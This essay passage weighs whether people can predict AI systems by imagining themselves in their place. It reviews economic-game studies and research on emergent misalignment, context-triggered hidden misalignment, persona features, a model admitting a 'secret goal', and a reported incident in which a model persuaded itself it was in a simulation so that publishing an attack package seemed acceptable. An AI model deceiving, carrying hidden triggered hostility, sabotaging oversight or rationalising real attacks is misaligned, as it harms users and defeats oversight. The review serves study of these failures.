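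Nobody in the experiment handed a decision to an AI, so these results show only what could happen. The model also covers a single decision. Someone who saw that the AI had given $19 too much might not ask it again, but with many decisions, such as how to invest, it can take years to learn whether the AI chose well.

### Generalizing from what an AI gets right

People can also mispredict an AI when questions have a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees it solve a hard problem will probably trust it with all mathematics. She would have made fewer mistakes with a model that could do only arithmetic, because she would have used it only for arithmetic.

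Researchers asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task. Seeing one answer usually didn't change people's expectations about an unrelated question. When people did generalize from one answer to another, they could be badly wrong. Llama 2, a model released by Meta in 2023, correctly worked out who was playing which position in a soccer match after some players had traded places, but got an almost identical question wrong. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second question right.

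Vafa and colleagues used these judgments to estimate which questions people would trust each of eight models with. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for users who trust a model whenever they are more than 50% sure of it, but worst for users who need to be 99% sure because mistakes would be serious. It answered more questions correctly than the other models, so people became more confident in it, including on questions it got wrong. But all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% level, so this is weak evidence that the more capable models were worse for cautious users.

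A small extra test gives some support for the idea that people generalize about a model as they would about a person. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions, knowing that each came from either a person or an AI, but not which. They then predicted whether the same person or AI would get another question right. Their confidence predicted people's performance better than it predicted the models'. This suggests that habits that work for people work less well for AI, but the test can't show that participants would treat an AI like a person if they knew it was an AI.

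A plausible reason is that people's abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do advanced calculus can nearly always add. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated too, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. According to He and colleagues, Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) showed that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models, although what is hard for a person may not be hard for a model.

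GPT-4o's economic choices also didn't fit human expectations well. It gave half of its tokens to a stranger but defected 90% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who saw only the first choice would probably have thought it generous and expected it to cooperate.

### Less trust in a partner that always cooperated

If people simply projected onto AI, they should treat it much as they treat other people. Several experiments have found that they don't. In Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants played five games online, and in some cases ChatGPT decided for the other player, who still received the earnings. When the use of AI was open, each participant made one decision for a human partner and another for ChatGPT:

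| Decision | Human partner | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in a trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in a stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Average amount returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |

The stag hunt gives better evidence than the prisoner's dilemma about why people cooperated less with ChatGPT. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so people's choices can't show what they expected. In the stag hunt, a player whose partner cooperates gets 8 by cooperating and only 5 by defecting, so a self-interested player should cooperate if she thinks her partner is more likely than not to do so. The lower rate of cooperation with ChatGPT in this game suggests that some participants expected less cooperation from it. In a questionnaire, participants also described AI as less trustworthy and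 cooperative than people.

They were wrong about both of these games, in which ChatGPT always cooperated. But it usually returned little in the trust game, so the people who kept their money were right to be wary. The study used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, and later models may behave differently.

In the last row of the table, receivers returned less when ChatGPT had made the sender's decision, even though the money they kept came at the expense of the person ChatGPT was playing for. Low expectations can't explain this, because receivers decide how much to return after the sender has already trusted them, so they have nothing left to predict.

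In other sessions, participants didn't know whether they were dealing with a person or ChatGPT. They expected many players to let ChatGPT decide, but still chose much as they did with a human partner. This fits Gordon's proposal that people make no adjustment by default.

### Expecting cooperation and taking advantage of it

Other experiments have asked people directly what they expected. In a study co-authored by the philosopher Jurgis Karpus, people expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans but exploited them more than they exploited humans (The Next Web, 2021). Another co-author, Bahador Bahrami, said that people "are fine with letting the machine down".

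Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, had people play the prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory, either with other people or with an artificial agent acting on behalf of a person. People were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with another person in games played only once, but less likely to in repeated games. The researchers also recorded what players expected their partner to do, and found that defecting while expecting the partner to cooperate was more common when the partner was artificial.

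These players may have predicted their partner quite well, but they didn't respond to the prediction as they would have with a person. They expected cooperation and defected anyway, which Krueger's account doesn't easily explain.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied whether people feel that different rules apply to machines, with 2,658 participants in Britain and the United States. In the first of two experiments, 1,153 people rated how appropriate it would be to divide £10 with a stranger in each of 11 ways. Some read that a person had chosen the split, and others that the person had left the choice to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the same rating as most others in their group, so they had a reason to report the common view instead of their own.

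Participants rated offers from a language model as less appropriate than the same offers from a person. The second experiment used games in which the receiver can refuse an offer, leaving both sides with nothing. Participants thought it more acceptable to refuse an offer from a machine than one from a human. But they considered refusal by a machine no less appropriate than refusal by a person, so they don't seem to object to a machine enforcing fairness.

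### How both sets of results can be true

Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "expect". Niszczota and Antoniou asked what would be appropriate for an AI to do, while He and colleagues asked what an AI would do. A person can assume that a machine will choose much as they would and still feel free to cheat it.

Where the studies measure similar things, their results are closer than they look. Participants in the study by He and colleagues expected the AI to cooperate 51% of the time, and those in the comparison group expected 56% of people to. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, people cooperated 6 or 7 points less with ChatGPT. Both results suggest that people make a small adjustment for AI. Participants in the first study should have lowered their expectations by about 45 points, because GPT-4o rarely cooperated, and those in the second should have raised theirs, because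 ChatGPT always did.

The results probably also depend on whether each participant faces both people and an AI, which invites a comparison. Dvorak and colleagues had each participant decide about both a person and ChatGPT. The students who guessed lower against chatbots than against people in a beauty contest had also faced both. In the study by He and colleagues, each participant predicted the choices of either an AI or people, and the average prediction for the beauty contest was 49 in both groups. People may know that an AI is different but not use that knowledge until a question draws attention to it.

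If so, reminding people that they are dealing with a machine will make them adjust their predictions, but they still won't know in which direction or how far. They may then rely on a stereotype of machines as cold and calculating, which would have led to good predictions of GPT-4o's choices in the prisoner's dilemma but poor ones when it was giving money away.

### A newer model that people could talk to

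People can also learn what an AI will do by asking it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people at two British universities played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. The experiment measured cooperation, not predictions, but its model was much newer than those in the other experiments and reasoned before answering.

Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication. When they could chat with the model before each game, they cooperated in 84%, and chatting before every round raised this by less than one percentage point. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the model. This difference was no longer reliable by the last three games.

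So people don't always cooperate less with a machine. The comparison isn't perfect, because most participants who chatted with the model were at a different university from those who chatted with people, and they had more time to talk. No one played another person without chatting, so the experiment also can't show whether the 49% was low because the partner was an AI.

The model's behavior may explain the effect of the chat. GPT-5.2 opened almost every game by cooperating, whether or not it had talked to the participant, and it rarely defected first. Yet without a chat, only 50 to 65% of participants cooperated in the first round. Some may have hoped to exploit the model, but others probably didn't know that it would cooperate. When participants could ask, the model's answer matched what it then did. That made talking to it more useful than talking to the contestants on *Golden Balls*, almost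 all of whom said they would split the money.

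## How humanlike language models are

Asking GPT-5.2 about its plans, as one might ask a person, worked well, but projecting one's own economic choices onto GPT-4o did not. Both systems learned from human writing, so they are hardly a random sample of possible minds. But a system can learn to predict people without working as they do, so it isn't obvious that imagining oneself in its place is a good way to predict it.

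### A character and the network that writes it

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that people can often reason about an AI assistant as they would about a person. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their theory starts from the two main stages of training. In the first, pre-training, a network learns to predict how a text continues. Developers call the result a base model. Much of the text is by or about people, so the network can't predict it well without learning how different characters behave. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the network needs some model of what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know.

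In post-training, developers train the network further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the answers they prefer. Marks and colleagues treat the reinforced answers as evidence about what the Assistant is like. The base model can already produce many characters, and post-training makes it more likely to produce the ones who would have given those answers.

On one view, the Assistant is a character, distinct from the network that produces its words. It makes sense to ask what a character believes and wants, even if it may be doubtful whether the network believes or wants anything. Readers ask this about Hamlet, who has no brain. Predicting Claude then means asking what the Assistant would do. This differs from asking what one would do oneself, because the Assistant is an unusually patient and well-informed character who knows that it is an AI. The prediction also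 holds only as long as the network stays in character and portrays the Assistant well.

### Insecure code and open hostility

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for the holes, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

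A person's prediction of the study's result would have depended on whose place she imagined herself in. If she imagined being a programmer paid to write bad code, she would expect to get used to writing it and otherwise stay the same. Marks and colleagues recommend asking instead what sort of person would give such an answer. Someone who hides security holes in a stranger's software is probably malicious, and a malicious person might well give dangerous medical advice. This reasoning leads to roughly the right prediction, but experts surveyed before the study came out found the result highly unexpected.

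Answering the second question also takes less simulation than it seems to, because a stereotype of malicious programmers would be enough. The students in Ross and colleagues' study likewise inferred character from conduct when they judged people who agreed to wear a sandwich board.

One reader of the essay objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model trained on it might have become well-meaning but careless. Whether this objection works depends on how many examples the model sees. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before training the Assistant has a 90% chance of being competent and kind, a 9% chance of being careless and a 1% chance of being malicious, and that these characters would write a given piece of insecure code with probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 50% respectively. After one example,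 the careless character is the most likely, at 60%, but after three the malicious character is, at 93%.

After thousands of examples of insecure code, the character a model adopts depends far more on which character would write such code more often than on how common each was at the start. The security flaws in the training data looked too blatant and regular for ordinary carelessness. Real training only loosely follows this calculation, though, since models trained on insecure code still answer most questions harmlessly.

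In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on subtly wrong advice made models slightly more malicious than training on obviously wrong advice did. This fits the idea that hiding an error is a sign of bad intent, although models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more joking answers, which the researchers left out.

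Wang and colleagues also tested models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models deceived people more and were more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly malicious. Someone could have predicted this quite well by thinking about a person who had got used to cheating at work.

### The same code on request

Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. These models did not turn hostile on the usual test questions. This is easy to predict through empathy, because a teacher who writes faulty code for a class isn't being malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this kind of training to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

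*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a related method with a less obvious result. Researchers trained models on several kinds of harmful data while telling them, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Once they removed this instruction, the models were much less misaligned than models trained without it. Marks and colleagues would say that the instruction explains the bad behavior, so the behavior is no longer evidence of a bad character during training. But someone who imagined being told every day that she was evil might have expected the instruction to make the models worse.

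Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the reversal was only partial. GPT-4.1, trained on the code for teaching, still gave misaligned answers when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

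The researchers also trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the researchers asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25% for GPT-4o and 43% for GPT-4.1.

People also behave differently in different settings, and it's easy to imagine someone who is kind at home and ruthless at work. But a request for a particular text format gives nobody a reason to be cruel. Someone imagining themselves in the model's place would not think to look for this trigger, and pleasant conversations wouldn't reveal it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the hostility that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, and the hostility still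 came back when the prompt resembled the code.

### What the Assistant shares with human characters

Researchers can also look for human characters inside the network. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into components called features that often correspond to recognizable ideas. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice and picked out 1,000 of 2.1 million features for further tests. The feature they called "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the hostile models behave better. Marks and colleagues add that the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text.

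Empathy doesn't provide predictions about a network's internal activity. But the Assistant shares features with villains in old texts, and there would be little reason to expect this if post-training had built it from scratch. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) likewise found that researchers could read emotions from the internal activity of base models as accurately as from that of their post-trained versions. So post-training doesn't seem to create this part of the models' likeness to humans.

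This evidence is stronger in one way than the brain scans of people judging similar others, because Wang and colleagues could change a feature and watch the behavior change. But it is only evidence about which features the network reuses, and a network could portray both a human villain and a hostile Assistant by a process unlike anything in a human brain. Marks and colleagues also warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would mostly find the humanlike features.

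*Story Imprinting* (2026) looks for similarities in behavior instead. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories about people helping each other. In 100 of them, someone insults the helper, who then gives subtly harmful advice. The Assistant later gave such advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user, and never with a polite one. In another experiment, the helpers' body language suggested that they disliked working on spreadsheets, and the Assistant became less likely to choose such work.

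A novelist who writes a hundred scenes about a vengeful expert doesn't usually become vengeful, so anyone who predicted the model's behavior by imagining being the author would have been wrong. The result also fits poorly with the persona selection model, because a story about a human shouldn't be evidence about an AI character. The Assistant copied characters more when it resembled them. It took on the habits of helpful characters more than dismissive ones, and of characters from elite universities more than otherwise identical characters from other universities. The network apparently represents the Assistant as similar to this kind of person.

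Some of the characters that language models play are not human. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it very unlikely that anything in post-training rewarded that goal. Someone who asked what secret she herself would keep would not have guessed it, though a science-fiction reader might have, because it is a cliché of stories about dangerous AI.

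### Mistakes and explanations

When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologized and said it was correct. Other models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry", although they could do much harder mathematics. No one who relied on empathy would expect these mistakes, because a person who can do advanced mathematics can add 3 and 5.

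Marks and colleagues don't count such mistakes against their theory. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know any better. Similarly, the network may be trying to portray a competent Assistant and failing. They suggest that Haiku had learned to be knowledgeable and also to say "no" to simple yes-or-no sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions, but couldn't combine the two.

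This may be right, but it protects the theory from evidence, much as blaming wrong inputs protects simulation theory. If humanlike behavior counts as good acting and strange behavior as bad acting, no behavior can refute the theory. The theory is more useful for showing the limits of empathy. A user can ask what the Assistant is trying to do, but she shouldn't infer what it can do from what a person with similar skills could do.

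A correct answer can also come from an unfamiliar process. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

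In the notation used earlier, the model's process *g* gave the same result as the human process *f*, but its explanation described *f*. This fits the distinction between character and network rather well, because the explanation is what a helpful person would say, while the network calculated the sum using *g*. People also misdescribe their own thinking. The shoppers who preferred the garments on the right didn't give the garments' position as their reason. But even if a shopper's explanation is wrong, another person may still predict her choice by making it herself, because they share the process that neither can describe. With a language model, the user may have neither a reliable explanation nor a similar process of her own to predict from.

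### A player that predicts but doesn't adapt

Repeated games show a different gap between people and models. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected every time. This earned it 90 points, compared with 72 if it had kept cooperating, so defecting made sense for a player who cared only about points. Like people, it became more forgiving when told that other players sometimes make mistakes.

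GPT-4's play in the second game is harder to explain. One player prefers football and the other ballet, and they earn points only if they choose the same one. Each player gets 10 points for meeting at their own favorite and 7 for meeting at the other's. People often solve this by taking turns. Against a program that alternated between the two, GPT-4 chose its favorite every time and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by taking turns.

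GPT-4 had noticed the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the other player's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round on, and from the third when it was only watching. Someone reasoning by empathy would expect a player who could predict the moves to act on those predictions. GPT-4 did start taking turns when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before each choice. In games with 195 human participants, this method also improved coordination, and people were more likely to think they were playing with a person.

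GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may not have this problem. But the result suggests that a model can have the right belief and the right goal without combining them as a person would. A predictor who adjusted only the beliefs and goals she imagined having would miss this.

### Predicting people without working like them

The best test of whether similar behavior implies similar processes is a model that behaves as much like people as possible. Marcel Binz and colleagues built one called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, on human choices. Pirolli (2025) reports in *Not Even Wrong* that the data covered over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 kinds of experiment. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the best specialized model for each task, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory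 of human cognition.

Pirolli replies that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behavior without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also argues that matching people's choices doesn't show that a model shares the mechanisms behind them. Similarly, a calculator gives 102 for 17 times 6, as a person would, but gets there by a different process. Centaur's developers found that its internal activity came to match human behavioral patterns more closely during training. This may suggest shared mechanisms, but a system that gets better at predicting people's choices will probably represent more of what those choices depend on, whatever process it uses.

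New tasks are a better test, because a wrong method can still give some right answers, as it does for a child who forgets to carry when adding. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that Centaur also predicted people better in kinds of experiments it had not trained on, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. So it has learned something more general than a list of answers. This makes Centaur useful to people who want to know what others will do, but it is much weaker evidence that they could predict Centaur by imagining themselves in its place in a situation unlike any psychology experiment.

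### What post-training does to the likeness

Binz and colleagues mainly wanted to know which language models predict people best. They collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, and measured the probability each model gave to what each person did. Post-trained models nearly always did worse than their base models. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These drops are small, but in the Qwen family of models, the drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even as the base models improved.

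*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. Each model predicted 10,050 decisions by people in multi-round games, including decisions by Akata and colleagues' participants. The table shows how often the base version predicted people better and how often the post-trained version did, excluding comparisons with unusable predictions.

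| Game | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and football or ballet | 81 | 13 |

In single-round games, however, the post-trained version was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model, and about twice as often when people chose between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes a model's predictions towards how people ought to choose. This helps in simple situations, where people often choose that way, but not after several rounds, when people have begun to retaliate or return favors.

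These results don't show that post-trained models are less like any particular person. A saint would also be bad at predicting people who bluff and take revenge, especially if she projected her own character onto them. Marks and colleagues' theory implies that a model should predict the average person less well if post-training changes it from one that can portray anyone into one that mostly portrays a helpful Assistant. Predicting people and behaving like them are also different abilities, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results in economic games showed.

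Training doesn't have to make models less humanlike. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that models trained on human preferences wrote longer and less varied answers than people do, but that training them on people's actual answers made their writing harder to tell apart from people's. Developers usually reward answers that people like to receive, which often differ from the answers people would write.

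### Whether anything acts outside the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has any goals besides the Assistant's. One extreme view compares the network to a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The opposite view compares it to an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

They also describe an intermediate case, a system that developers have trained to keep users engaged. It switches between several characters, changing to another whenever the user seems bored. None of the characters wants to keep the user talking, but the system acts as though something did. The user could understand every character perfectly and still not see why she had spent the whole evening talking to them.

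An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. The researchers wrote a message in which the user tosses a coin to decide whether Claude will solve a problem about dice (heads) or help poison a city's water supply (tails). They stopped the message just before the result and had the model finish it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

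A neutral simulator should have done the same, since Claude's preferences don't affect how a coin lands. But the network may just have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, which doesn't require an alien mind. Marks and colleagues don't think that this or their other observations settle the question.

There are two general reasons to expect the character to explain most of an assistant's behavior. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the base model already has, and reusing an existing character is easier than building a new source of goals. Both reasons could weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Networks that started from random numbers have learned superhuman chess this way without copying human games, so goal-directed behavior doesn't have to come from a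 human character.

Developers scaled up post-training a great deal in 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not get the impression that their theory became worse at predicting how assistants behave. But Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, says the company is less confident that the theory will hold for future systems. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* also accepts that characters explain much of what current models do, but doubts that a character will keep a superintelligent system safe.

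The 2026 post *RL creates split personas*, by a co-author of the study of conditional misalignment, predicts that with enough reinforcement learning, a model will learn to adopt whichever character is most likely to earn a reward in a given context. The same model could then be considerate in conversation and ruthless in a difficult coding task. The post reports no new experiments, but the results with fish recipes and Python strings show that training can split a model's character in this way.

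The paper also discusses an incident that Anthropic reported. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that if it was connected to the real internet, publishing a certain software package would be a real attack and not okay. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognize the authorities that certified its connections, though those authorities were real. If training had rewarded successful attacks and never punished a model for mistaking the real internet for a simulation, it would have favored the belief that the model was in a simulation, whether or not that was true.

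People often find excuses to do what benefits them, so someone who had done this herself might have predicted that the model would too. But she would probably have expected the model to drop the excuse once there was strong enough evidence against it, as most people do. If the post is right, more training of this kind would make the model keep the excuse even then, though it could still tell real connections from simulated ones when asked.
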